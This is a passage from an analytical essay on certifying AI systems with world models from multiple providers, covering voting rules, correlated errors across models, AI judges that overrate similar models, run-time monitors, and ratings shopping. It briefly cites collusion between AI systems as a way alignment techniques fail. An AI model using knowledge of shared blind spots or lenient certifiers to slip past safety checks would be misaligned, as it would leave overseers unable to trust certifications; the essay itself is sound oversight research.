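Splitting the market among providers can raise the risk of disaster if a country can absorb only a limited number of failures. Suppose again that it can cope with nine failures but not ten. One shared model gives a 1% chance of disaster. Two independent providers with 50 systems each give 2%, and ten providers with ten systems each give almost 10%, because any one of them can cause a disaster alone. With twelve providers, none of which has more than nine systems, at least two would have to be wrong at once, and the chance drops to about 0.6%. Hadfield and Clark suggest limits on market share to keep competition alive. A regulator could also set the limit low enough that the country could survive the failure of every system certified by any one provider.

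Both arrangements make attacks less profitable. The attacker in the earlier example made $5 million from a gap in a model that 100 systems shared. If two providers split the market evenly, the same gap works against only 50 systems and the attacker breaks even. Under cross-checking, the attacker has to find a weakness that both models miss, which should cost more than finding a gap in either.

### Disagreement as a warning

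Suppose three providers estimate the yearly chance that a grid controller causes serious harm and get 0.1%, 0.2% and 40%. The regulator can ask the third provider which scenario accounts for its figure. If the provider points to a continent-wide heatwave, the other two have to justify leaving it out of their models. If they can't, they add it, which improves later certificates.

If providers simply split the market, no two models ever judge the same system, so years might pass without anyone noticing that one provider's estimates differ wildly from a rival's. Each provider could instead recheck a random sample of the other's systems. If two providers have each certified 50 systems, and a gap in one model has led it to pass 12 unsafe ones, a random sample of ten of its systems will include at least one of the 12 about 95% of the time. Sampling ten systems from each provider would take 20 extra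 certifications, while full cross-checking would take 100. The recheck works only if the rival's model includes the hazard that the first model is missing.

Hadfield and Clark hope that rivals will do some of this unprompted, because private regulators have an incentive to watch their competitors and might expose those that cheat to win customers. The incentive seems real, but a rival would need access to the certified system and its safety specification. It would also need to gain something from the discovery. It would if the regulator suspends the faulty provider, but not if developers prefer whichever provider refuses certification least often. Hadfield and Clark also warn that private regulators may collude, and two providers that each knew of weaknesses in the other's model could easily agree to say nothing. Paying providers for every confirmed gap would give them a reason to report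 what they find.

### Turning three verdicts into one

When several models evaluate the same system, the regulator needs a rule for combining their results. Suppose three independent models each pass 1% of unsafe systems and reject 5% of safe ones.

| Rule | Unsafe systems wrongly passed | Safe systems wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| One model decides alone | 1% | 5% |
| Any one of the three may pass a system | 3% | 0.01% |
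| At least two must pass it | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| All three must pass it | 0.0001% | 14% |

Majority voting makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single model. An unsafe system passes only if exactly two models err (3 × 0.01² × 0.99) or all three do (0.01³), a total probability of 0.03%. Requiring unanimous approval lets even fewer unsafe systems through, but a safe system then passes only if all three models approve it, which happens 86% of the time (0.95³).

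That strictness means refusing many more safe systems. Suppose 1,000 systems apply, of which 100 are unsafe. On average, majority voting wrongly refuses between six and seven safe systems and passes 0.03 unsafe ones, while unanimity wrongly refuses 128 and passes almost no unsafe ones. Moving from majority voting to unanimity means refusing about 4,100 extra safe systems for each additional unsafe system stopped. That could be justified for an AI that controls a national grid, but it is hard to justify for a delivery robot.

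Unanimity looks worse when errors overlap. Suppose half of each model's errors come from a cause that affects all three. Requiring unanimity instead of a majority then reduces the share of unsafe systems that pass only from 0.51% to 0.50%, while raising the share of safe systems refused from under 3% to nearly 10%.

These figures assume that errors are scattered at random. Majority voting does worst when two of the three models share a blind spot, because the one model that includes the heatwave is outvoted. The regulator could get most of both benefits by following the majority unless a dissenting provider can name the scenario behind its refusal and the regulator finds that scenario credible. In the example, the regulator would have to look into the roughly 128 safe systems that get at least one refusal, but it wouldn't have to turn them away.

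Provider outages also stop certification more often under unanimity than under majority voting. If each of three providers is unavailable 1% of the time and the outages are independent, certification stops about 3% of the time under unanimity. Majority voting needs only two providers, so certification stops about 0.03% of the time.

### Taking the highest estimate

World models can give probabilities as well as verdicts, so a regulator could compare the highest of the three harm estimates with the legal limit. This gives the same result as unanimity, since the highest estimate is below the limit only when all three are. Comparing the middle estimate gives the same result as majority voting.

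As with the earlier committee of wise people, the highest estimate can't be too low if at least one provider's model is right. The middle estimate can be. But separate providers have no common scale of weights to show which models are too implausible to count. A regulator could score providers on past forecasts and drop the worst, but models that omit a rare hazard score slightly better in years when it doesn't occur. It would be safer to drop only providers that do badly on everyday predictions, such as tomorrow's demand for electricity.

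Taking the highest estimate from several providers works only if at least one model is right about everything that matters for the system. Say provider A's model includes continent-wide heatwaves but assumes that pedestrians keep their distance from stalled robots, while provider B's has realistic crowds but only regional heatwaves. Each puts the yearly chance that a delivery robot causes serious harm at 0.5%. If the real danger is a robot that stalls in a crowd during a continent-wide heatwave, the true figure could be 5%, but the highest estimate would still be 0.5% because neither model includes both conditions. A single model that included both would have shown the higher risk.

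Providers may also describe the world in terms that don't match. One might model the grid hour by hour and count households without power, while another models a whole economy and counts deaths. The regulator can't sensibly take the higher of those numbers. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the safety specification as expressed in terms of the world model. They add that a more abstract model can make a specification easier to write, with some loss of accuracy. Two providers would therefore have to translate the same legal rule into different terms, and either could get the translation wrong. A disagreement between them might then come from the wording and provide no information about hazards.

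The simplest way to combine several providers' assessments is to use only their verdicts and ignore the numbers, but this loses information, because an estimate just under the limit and one far below it both become a pass. The regulator could also define harm by something that anyone can observe, such as an injury that needs hospital treatment, and require every model to predict it. Or the providers could use a common modelling language like the one ARIA is developing. This would also let the regulator connect one provider's model of heatwaves to another's model of crowds, but then all the providers' models would share the language's gaps.

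### Cost, expertise and weak providers

The obvious objection is cost. With the earlier figures of $500 million to build a model and $1 million to run each certification, one provider can certify 100 systems for $6 million each. Two providers cost $11 million per system if they split the market and $12 million if both check every system. Most of the increase comes from building the second model, so a regulator that has paid for two models gives up a great deal of protection if it splits the market to save the last $1 million per system.

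A harder version of the objection assumes a fixed budget, so that several models are each worse than the one they replace. How much worse they can be depends on how often they make the same errors. Two independent models that each had a 10% chance of a serious error would do as well under cross-checking as a single model with a 1% chance. If the second model is wrong half the time that the first is, each can have only a 2% chance of error to match the single model. So several weaker models can beat a stronger one, but only if they tend to fail in different cases.

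The harm from spreading scarce experts over several models depends on how the regulator uses the models. In the earlier example, 60 auditors each had a 5% chance of spotting a gap. If 20 of them study each of three models, the chance that somebody spots a particular gap in a particular model falls from 95% to 64%. Under market splitting, that is a loss for the provider's customers. Under unanimity, a gap does harm only if all three models have it, and then all 60 auditors have a chance to find it. The chance that at least one does is again 95%, and correcting one model is enough to block the unsafe systems. This calculation leaves out the time auditors need to learn their way around a model, which they would now spend on three.

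The harm a weak provider does depends on the voting rule. Under unanimity, a provider that passes everything adds nothing but does no harm. Under majority voting it is dangerous, because an unsafe system then needs only one pass from the other two models, so 2% of unsafe systems get through, twice as many as with a single good provider. A provider that refuses everything prevents anyone from getting a certificate under unanimity. Any regime with several providers therefore needs a minimum standard for joining, and Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would need their own technical experts and steady funding to enforce one.

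Some markets may be too small for several providers. Hadfield and Clark point out that if only two or three companies develop a type of AI, it is difficult to sustain a competitive market of regulators. Cross-checking helps a little because every provider serves every customer. But providers don't really compete for customers who have no choice, so this arrangement gives up much of what regulatory markets are meant to achieve.

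### Different methods in place of different providers

A second method of checking, even a crude one, can catch more of a provider's errors than a second provider would. Suppose the first provider passes 1% of unsafe systems. An equally accurate second provider that repeats half of those errors leaves 0.5% of unsafe systems undetected. A simple test that misses 10% of unsafe systems, for reasons unrelated to the provider's errors, leaves 0.1%. The test would still be the better choice if it missed almost half of all unsafe systems.

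Dung and Mai draw the same lesson for AI alignment techniques, the methods developers use to make AI systems behave as intended. They argue that researchers should often prefer a technique with a higher failure rate to one that fails less but in the same conditions as existing techniques. They compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities or collusion between AI systems. Three techniques that suit today's standard training process, including training on people's ratings of answers and training on an AI's ratings, shared almost all of their weaknesses. By contrast, only one condition threatened both debate between AI systems in front of a human judge and a technique in which researchers find and alter the internal patterns that represent concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory, and it rests on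 their judgement rather than measured failure rates.

For certificates, the nearest equivalent is to combine a proof with methods that don't rely on the same world model. Dalrymple and colleagues describe several, though they don't present them as a cure for monoculture:

- Testing runs the system itself. The strongest forms use software that searches automatically for inputs that make the system fail, and some of these tools look at its internal states as well as its answers. Testing has its own assumption, which is that the test conditions resemble those the system will meet in use.
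- Redundant sensors can check each other. If a car detects obstacles with cameras, radar and laser ranging, and the failures are independent, all three will rarely miss the same obstacle.
- Run-time monitors check whether the world model's assumptions still hold while the system operates. In their example of a self-driving car, a monitor that finds a broken assumption hands over to a backup system, which has a narrower safety specification and a world model that assumes less about the surroundings.

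A monitor could have caught the heatwave problem even if nobody had thought of heatwaves. The grid controller's certificate assumes that neighbouring countries have electricity to spare, and a monitor can measure that directly. When the spare capacity falls below the assumed level, for whatever reason, the controller could switch to a power-rationing plan. This works only for assumptions that somebody has written down and that instruments can measure in time.

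Some specifications need no world model because they concern only what goes into a system and what comes out. Dalrymple and colleagues mention machines that nobody can log in to without the correct credentials, and DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. They also mention AI hardware that works only in a set place, for a set time, or until someone switches it off remotely. Such specifications would hold even if every provider's model had the same gap, and a regulator could require them alongside any certificate. But they cover only narrow properties. No specification of this kind can stop a trading agent from destabilising a market, because it would have to describe how the market responds.

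## Would separately built models make separate errors?

In the earlier example, requiring two providers to approve every system cut the expected damage from 100 units to 1 when their errors were independent, but only to 50 when they shared half their errors. A second provider therefore helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the first provider's. Nobody has built two world models for certification and compared them, so the evidence here comes from software engineering, language models and climate science, where people have built the same thing several times.

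Software engineers first proposed this idea in 1978 and call it N-version programming. Separate teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. Engineers hope that teams working apart will make different mistakes. Writing N versions costs about N times as much as writing one, so the method was used mostly in safety-critical systems. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that cheap AI-written code has revived interest in it.

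### Why teams that never meet fail on the same cases

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved that working apart isn't enough, even if the teams share nothing except the specification:

1. Imagine every team that could have written the program. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of those teams whose program fails on x. This is the difficulty of x.
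2. Pick two teams at random. On a given input, each team's program fails with probability θ(x). The teams work independently, so both programs fail with probability θ(x)².
3. Now average over the inputs that arise in use. One program fails with a probability equal to the average of θ, and both fail with a probability equal to the average of θ².
4. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Rearranging this gives the result:

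P(both fail) = (average θ)² + variance of θ

If the two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail would be just the first term. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, so whenever some inputs are harder than others, the programs fail together more often than independence predicts. When one program fails, the input was probably a hard one, so the other is more likely to fail too.

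For world models, the inputs are hazards, and θ is the share of competent teams whose model would omit a given hazard. In each row of this invented example, the average model omits 1% of hazards. H is again the rate of joint failure divided by the rate expected if the models failed independently.

| How omissions are spread | Chance that two models both omit a hazard | H |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of teams omit each hazard | 0.01% | 1 |
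| 0.5% of teams omit each of the easy 95%, and 10.5% omit each of the hard 5% | 0.06% | about 6 |
| No team omits the easy 95%, and 20% omit each of the hard 5% | 0.2% | 20 |
| No team omits the easy 99%, and every team omits the hard 1% | 1% | 100 |

An auditor who checked one model at a time would see the same 1% in every row. In the last row, a second provider adds nothing, even though the two providers' staff have never met.

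Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that difficulty in this sense depends on the process people use to develop the versions, so it isn't a fixed property of a hazard. If every team learns from the same fifty years of weather records, a heatwave missing from those records is difficult for all of them, even if it would be obvious to someone with older records.

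Adding more versions also helps less than it would if their failures were independent. In one illustration by Eckhardt and Lee, the average program fails on 0.02% of inputs, and no input causes more than 10% of teams' programs to fail. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would fail less than once in a billion inputs. When they account for some inputs being harder than others, reaching that rate takes seventeen programs.

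Adding models to a majority vote makes errors more likely on inputs that most teams get wrong. Suppose 60% of teams would omit a hazard. A majority of five models would omit it 68% of the time, compared with 60% for a single model. All five would omit it only 8% of the time, so requiring unanimous approval works much better here.

### Choosing methods that fail in different places

Eckhardt and Lee assume that all teams come from one pool. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the theory to teams that have to use different methods, such as different programming languages or testing procedures. Each method has its own difficulties, θA and θB, and the formula becomes:

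P(both fail) = average θA × average θB + covariance of θA and θB

This has the same form as Ghanem's formula for flaws that escape a certifier. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, if the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. Two programs can then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose half of all hazards involve weather and half involve crowds. A model that learns from records omits 1.8% of weather hazards and 0.2% of crowd hazards. A model that engineers write by hand omits 0.2% of weather hazards and 1.8% of crowd hazards. Each omits 1% of hazards overall. If their omissions are independent within each hazard type, both models omit the same hazard 1.8% × 0.2% = 0.0036% of the time, about a third of the 0.01% expected if their omissions were independent across all hazards.

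Littlewood and colleagues call it moot whether anyone can use negative covariance in practice, because no one can currently justify assuming it for a real application. Littlewood and Miller found it only once, in a rather contrived experiment. It is safer to conclude that if two methods are equally reliable on average and differ at all in what is hard for them, a pair that uses both should be more reliable than a pair that uses one of them twice.

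If one method is much worse than another, its programs may fail so often that a mixed pair does worse than two programs from the better method. The best pair can also combine two methods that are each second-rate. The benefit of mixing also depends on the voting rule. Littlewood and Miller proved that when a system fails only if every version fails, it is best, all else being equal, to spread the versions evenly over the available methods. No such simple rule holds for majority votes among three versions, and mixing methods can even make the system less reliable.

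### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor in a simplified missile-defence system. The students worked from one specification, which researchers had debugged in an earlier experiment, and were told not to discuss the project with each other.

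Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Every student got a different set, so that the tests wouldn't remove the same faults from all the programs. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

The programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed together. Writing the programs at different universities didn't help much either, since every common fault that Knight and Leveson analysed appeared in programs from both.

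About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one student overlooked one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. Knight and Leveson blame gaps in the students' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, not the specification. A blind spot in a world model is similar to a forgotten case in a geometry problem.

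Having several programs still helped a great deal. The average program failed on 0.07% of inputs, and the average group of three, deciding by majority, failed on 0.004%. This was roughly an eighteenfold improvement, whereas independent failures would have given an improvement of several hundredfold. Littlewood and colleagues also note that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

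### The dispute over the experiment

The result drew years of criticism, mainly from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students. They objected that Knight and Leveson had used classroom programmers, a small problem, too few acceptance tests and no strict development discipline. They argued that their own experiments had followed better practice and had found very few identical faults. In one experiment, six teams wrote the program in six different languages, and only one pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

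Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that none of the critics' experiments had tested independence. Counting identical faults doesn't test it, because programs can fail on the same input for different reasons. In their own experiment, some of the faults that made programs fail on the same inputs were in unrelated parts of the programs. They added that their students' programs failed far less often than those in the one experiment by their critics that allowed a comparison. The average program in that experiment failed on 27% of the inputs, though the inputs may have been unusually hard.

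The best evidence came from a later NASA-led experiment, which tested 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs. Its development method was close to the one the critics recommended, and one of the critics was on the team. The team also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. A majority vote of three programs again did better than one program, with a failure rate of 0.02% against 0.6%.

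The critics may still be right that a stricter process would remove some common faults, since nobody has run the controlled comparison that would settle this. The programs were also short, at most about a thousand lines, and were written by students. But careful testing may be worst at finding the faults that programs share. Knight and Leveson cite a study by Shimeall and Leveson of eight programs, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused programs to fail together. A likely reason is that people who write tests overlook the same cases as people who write programs. If so, auditors who check a world model for missing hazards will tend to find the ones that a rival provider would also have caught.

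### Language models that agree on wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a benchmark run at Stanford, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions from a leaderboard on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

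The 60% is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not the chance that one errs when the other does. Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong. If their errors are independent, they both fail on about 10 questions and might give the same wrong answer on 6 of those. If they fail on exactly the same 100 questions, they might give the same wrong answer on 60. The agreement rate is 60% in both cases, but H is 1 in the first and 10 in the second. This rate is even less useful for certificates, because the only way to be wrong about an unsafe system is to pass it, so two providers that are both wrong about it always agree.

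Kim and colleagues do establish that models' wrong answers follow a common pattern. Models agreed more on their errors when they shared a company or an architecture, and more accurate models agreed more even after controlling for both factors. On Helm, accuracy had a larger effect than company. When two models were both wrong, coming from the same company raised their rate of agreement by about 2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation rise in either model's accuracy raised it by more than 5.

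Models from different companies may not be independent. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between them. A regulator who relied on providers' public statements about their models' origins would have counted the two as independent.

Part of the accuracy effect may be harmless, because some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and accurate models are more likely to choose those when they err. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike and ignores that some questions are harder.

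Shared errors can bias the results when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues used a strong model's answers as the answer key for other models. This judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked an incorrect answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated models more accurate than itself. As discussed earlier, a certifier that shares a base model with the systems it certifies could overrate them in the same way.

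### Are better models becoming more alike?

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, approached the question with a different measure. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance, so raw agreement makes accurate models look similar even if they have nothing in common. To correct for this, Goel and colleagues start from an existing measure of how far two models succeed and fail on the same questions:

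similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two models are each 90% accurate and their errors are independent, they will be right or wrong together on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If they are actually right or wrong together on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Both are then wrong on 5.5% of questions, compared with 1% under independence, so when one model errs, the other also errs 55% of the time. Goel and colleagues refine the formula to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to use the probability each model assigns to each option.

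One study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one only with models from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. Question difficulty doesn't seem to explain much of this, because the models were only slightly more alike on harder questions. The trend was stronger among models that developers had further trained to follow instructions. Using a different architecture may not be enough to make models less alike.

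Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge other models' written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge from Alibaba's Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Meta model 67% correct, although the Meta model was more accurate (51% against 41%) when both answered the same questions as multiple choice. So it isn't enough for a certifier to come from a different company than the system it certifies. These results are correlations, and Goel and colleagues note that proving similarity causes the higher scores would require making a model less similar to others without making it worse.

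The newest models can still be a good choice despite their greater similarity. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which employers ranked applicants with language models, and employers did best overall if each used a recent model from a different company. Those models were more alike than a random selection, but their accuracy outweighed the similarity.

### Questions that every model gets wrong

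A regulator with several providers cares most about hazards that all of them miss, but can't tell how many there are by comparing models two at a time. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this for any group of three or more models. Suppose models A, B and C answer four questions. In one case, A alone is wrong on the first, B alone on the second, C alone on the third, and all three on the fourth. In another, A and B are wrong on the first, A and C on the second, B and C on the third, and nobody on the fourth. In both cases, each model gets two questions wrong and each pair is wrong together exactly once. Pairwise comparisons therefore give the same results, even though all three models fail together on a quarter of the questions in the first case and on none in the second.

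Chen therefore measured joint failure directly on 67 models from 21 providers, including the strongest public models of mid-2026. The table shows three of the tests. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Test | Best model wrong | Every model wrong | Share of the best model's errors that all the others also make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (67 models, 330 questions) | 16.4% | 5.2% | 31% |
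| Competition programming (18 models, 63 problems) | 17.5% | 7.9% | 45% |
| Graduate science, multiple choice (52 models, 130 questions) | 15.4% | 0% | 0% |

On the mathematics questions, Chen fitted a statistical model to the correlations between pairs of AI models. It predicted that all 67 would fail on about 2.1% of questions, well under half the actual rate. The gap grew with the number of AI models. A regulator who tested two providers would therefore overestimate the benefit of using five.

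The 5.2% comes from only 17 questions, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 3% and 8%. Some of the 17 may have wrong official answers, which would make it look as if every model had failed, and newer models would probably solve some of the others. The overlap is still striking, even though the pool contained many weak models, because adding a model can never increase the number of questions that every model gets wrong.

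The science questions show how much the form of a test matters. When Chen removed the options from 79 of them and asked for free answers, every model failed on 10, or 12.7%. As multiple choice, each of the 79 had been answered correctly by at least one model. With options to choose from, at least one of many models is likely to pick the right answer, if only by luck. A panel of five AI judges graded the free answers, so shared errors among the judges could have affected the count. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about the evidence from Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues, who relied mostly on multiple choice. Finding the hazards that matter to a power grid is an open question, with no list of options that includes the answer.

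Chen also found some support for mixing models. In one test, three different models of similar quality beat three answers from the single best model by about 2.7 percentage points on average. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 for repeated answers from one model. But when Chen mixed models regardless of quality, weak models outvoted the strong one, and the majority vote did worse than the best model in the group by 2 points on one set of questions and 10 on a harder set. Littlewood and colleagues would expect this, because a second opinion has to be both different and nearly as good to help.

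### How many climate models are there really?

Climate science is the field closest to certification, because its models describe the physical world and cover some hazards, such as heatwaves, that would also matter in certification. Research centres maintain dozens of climate models, but many share code. Norway's NorESM was developed from an American model, and British, French and Italian centres all use the same ocean model, NEMO. Climate scientists therefore don't treat each model as independent, and some give less weight to models that closely resemble others.

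A standard formula shows how quickly the count shrinks. If *n* models have errors of equal size, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of this many independent models:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With 30 models and an error correlation ρ of 0.3, the effective number of independent models is about 3. Adding more models can never raise this number above 1/ρ, which here is 3.3.

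Models without common code also share errors. For several generations, most climate models have produced too strong a band of rain south of the equator in the Pacific, partly because they all have to approximate clouds that are too small for them to simulate. Another modelling centre wouldn't remove this kind of error, because it comes from gaps in the science. World models used for certification would have the same problem with anything that nobody yet understands well, including how people will behave around advanced AI. Agreement among thirty of them would be little evidence that they were right if they all used the same approximation.

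### What would make world models differ

Of the things a regulator could vary, using separate teams seems to do the least to prevent shared errors. Drawing programmers from two campuses didn't prevent them in the Knight and Leveson experiment, and building language models at separate companies doesn't either. Separation can also stop people from catching each other's mistakes. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Airbus used diverse software on its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft, but Boeing decided against it for the 777 because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which helps guard against errors in the requirements. Providers that never talk can't warn each other that a heatwave is missing from a model. A regulator could get some of the benefits of both separation and communication by having each provider submit its model and list of hazards before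 seeing anyone else's, then letting them compare.

Different data should matter more, particularly for learned models. If one provider trains on recent grid records and another on longer climate reconstructions and insurance claims, a continent-wide heatwave is less likely to be missing from both. The evidence on shared components was mixed in the image and text experiments, which suggests comparing the models' training data as well as their ancestry.

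It is harder to ensure that models like Scientist AI use different hypotheses, because models built from the same data and the same prior would converge as they improved. Language models show a similar trend, though nobody has established why. Providers could start from different priors or generate theories in different ways, for example one from past disasters and another from engineering diagrams. This would make some of the models worse on average, so the regulator would have to check that they were still useful.

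Using a different method is probably the strongest option. A learned model and a cautious hand-written one are built so differently that they are almost bound to have different weaknesses. This will work better for a delivery robot's brakes than for a trading agent's effect on a market, which is hard to model by hand. If there are more providers than methods and every provider has to pass a system, Littlewood and Miller's result favours dividing the providers as evenly as possible among the methods. With five providers and three methods, two would use the first, two the second and one the third.

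### Measuring the overlap before relying on it

Littlewood and colleagues conclude that people have to measure the dependence between versions rather than assume there is none, whatever the providers do to make their models differ. If the regulator tests the providers on systems it knows to be unsafe, as suggested earlier, it should count how often two providers pass the same system and how often all of them do.

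Such a test can expose a large overlap with a fairly small sample, but it can't prove that errors are independent. If two providers each pass 1% of unsafe systems and share half of these errors, about 0.5% of unsafe systems pass both, and a test with 600 unsafe systems has a 95% chance of catching at least one joint error. To show at 95% confidence that fewer than 0.01% pass both, as independence would imply, the regulator would need to test about 30,000 unsafe systems and find no joint errors. Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion about software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that experiments can't justify assuming independence where the required reliability is extremely high. Tests on this scale are possible for a single narrow system. Engineers ran one on the software that shuts down Britain's Sizewell B nuclear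 reactor, where 99% confidence in a failure rate below one in a thousand takes about 4,600 demands without a failure.

Until a regulator has such measurements, it could sensibly assume that separately built learned models share between a third and a half of their errors. The shared portion was 31% and 45% in Chen's mathematics and programming tests, and about half for most of the commercial systems that Toups and colleagues studied. These figures come from tests with known answers, so the overlap on hazards that nobody has thought of could well be higher.

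The choice of test cases matters as much as their number. The regulator can only include hazards it already knows, and providers are likely to know them too. To get closer to real blind spots, it could ask providers to name hazards without giving them a list. It could also use surprises that occurred after the providers finished collecting data, such as an unusual blackout or market crash, and check whether each model had treated the event as possible. If two models each missed 20 of 100 such events, both would miss about 4 of the same events if their errors were independent, and 10 if half of each model's misses were shared.

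## Does competition among certifiers raise or lower standards?

A regulator can measure how much its providers' errors overlap today, but the providers may change once they compete for business. Competition may reward accuracy, because a provider that misses hazards loses its reputation and then its customers, or it may reward leniency, because developers want certificates and go to whichever provider is most likely to grant one. Both happen in existing certification markets. Which effect is stronger seems to depend mainly on who chooses the certifier, who pays it, and how soon anyone discovers its errors.

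### Why a lenient provider can win

Suppose a provider could win ten more customers a year by loosening its world model slightly, for example by giving less weight to heatwaves. At $3 million profit per customer, it would gain $30 million a year. Suppose also that only a once-in-a-century disaster would reveal the change, and that the disaster would destroy the provider's $1 billion business. The expected cost would be $10 million a year, so loosening the model would be profitable. If the same change caused a visible accident every other year, the expected cost would be $500 million a year, and a sensible provider would not make the change.

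Rivalry also reduces what a provider has to lose. A sole provider might be worth $5 billion, which raises the expected cost of the same disaster to $50 million a year, and it has no rivals to take customers from. Its weakness is more likely to be laziness, since no competing model would expose its omissions.

Standards can fall even if every certifier is honest. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models sellers who collect several honest ratings and publish only the best. The published ratings are therefore too favourable, and the bias grows with the complexity of the product because honest agencies disagree more about complex products.

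The same thing could happen with harm bounds. Suppose the limit is a one in ten thousand chance of serious harm per year, and a system's true risk is twice that. Providers make independent errors, and the developer uses whichever estimate is lowest:

| Typical size of a provider's error | Passes with one provider | Passes with the best of three | Passes with the best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| A factor of 1.3 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1% |
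| A factor of 2 | 16% | 40% | 82% |
| A factor of 3 | 27% | 62% | 96% |

Shopping around for a certifier matters little for a simple machine that every provider understands, but a great deal for a trading agent whose effect on a market no one can reliably predict. If the three providers always made the same error, a developer would gain nothing by choosing among them. The differences that make cross-checking useful therefore also make shopping around easier when a developer needs only one certificate.

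### Three rating agencies, one view of the housing market

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Since the 1970s, the company that issues a bond has usually chosen the agency and paid for the rating. Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch issue most ratings, and before 2008 they competed hard to rate securities backed by American mortgages.

Many of these securities were collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which pool mortgage bonds and sell claims on them in layers. The bottom layers absorb the first losses, so the top layer loses money only if many mortgages default together. Its rating therefore depends on how strongly the model links defaults to one another. By the mid-2000s, all three agencies used versions of the same method, the Gaussian copula, which represents that link as a set of correlations. Their data came mostly from decades in which house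 prices had fallen in some regions but never across the whole country. A world model that includes regional heatwaves but no continent-wide ones makes the same mistake of underestimating how likely many failures are to happen at once.

S&P put the chance that a top-rated CDO would default within five years at 0.12%. About 28% did, more than 200 times the forecast, according to Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012). Of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006, 83% were later downgraded, according to *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011) by the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. In a 2007 speech, *Absence of Fear*, the fund manager Robert Rodriguez recalled Fitch's staff telling him that their model assumed rising house prices and would start to break down if prices stayed flat for long.

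So the three competing agencies differed very little. Shared data and methods explain part of this, but competition also made them more alike. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2011) includes an internal email from 2004 in which an S&P employee reported losing a large mortgage deal to Moody's because Moody's required much less protection against losses. An agency that had modelled a nationwide fall in house prices would have lost many more deals. The agencies also gave banks access to their rating software, so banks could adjust a deal until it just earned the top grade.

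Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found that layers of collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) with top ratings from both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than layers with a top rating from only one of them, even though investors had paid more for the second rating. The agency with stricter assumptions tended to adjust its result upwards to match the other's. Requiring two certificates removes the gain from shopping for a lenient certifier, but a developer that chooses and pays both certifiers can still press the stricter one to give way.

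Defenders of the rating agencies usually argued that reputation kept them honest. Frank Partnoy (1999), a legal scholar, argued in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* that reputation had stopped mattering much because regulators had written ratings into their rules. Banks and pension funds could hold a bond only if it had a good rating, whether or not they believed the rating. He called this a regulatory licence. An AI certificate that the law requires before deployment would be a regulatory licence from the start, and a developer would pay for it even if nobody thought it was informative.

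### What happened as Fitch grew

The mortgage collapse had many causes, so it can't show how competition affected ratings. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) looks at ordinary corporate bonds instead. Fitch was a minor agency until mergers in 1997 and 2000 made it a serious rival to Moody's and S&P. Its share grew faster in some industries than others, so Becker and Milbourn could compare how the two older agencies behaved where Fitch was strong and where it was weak.

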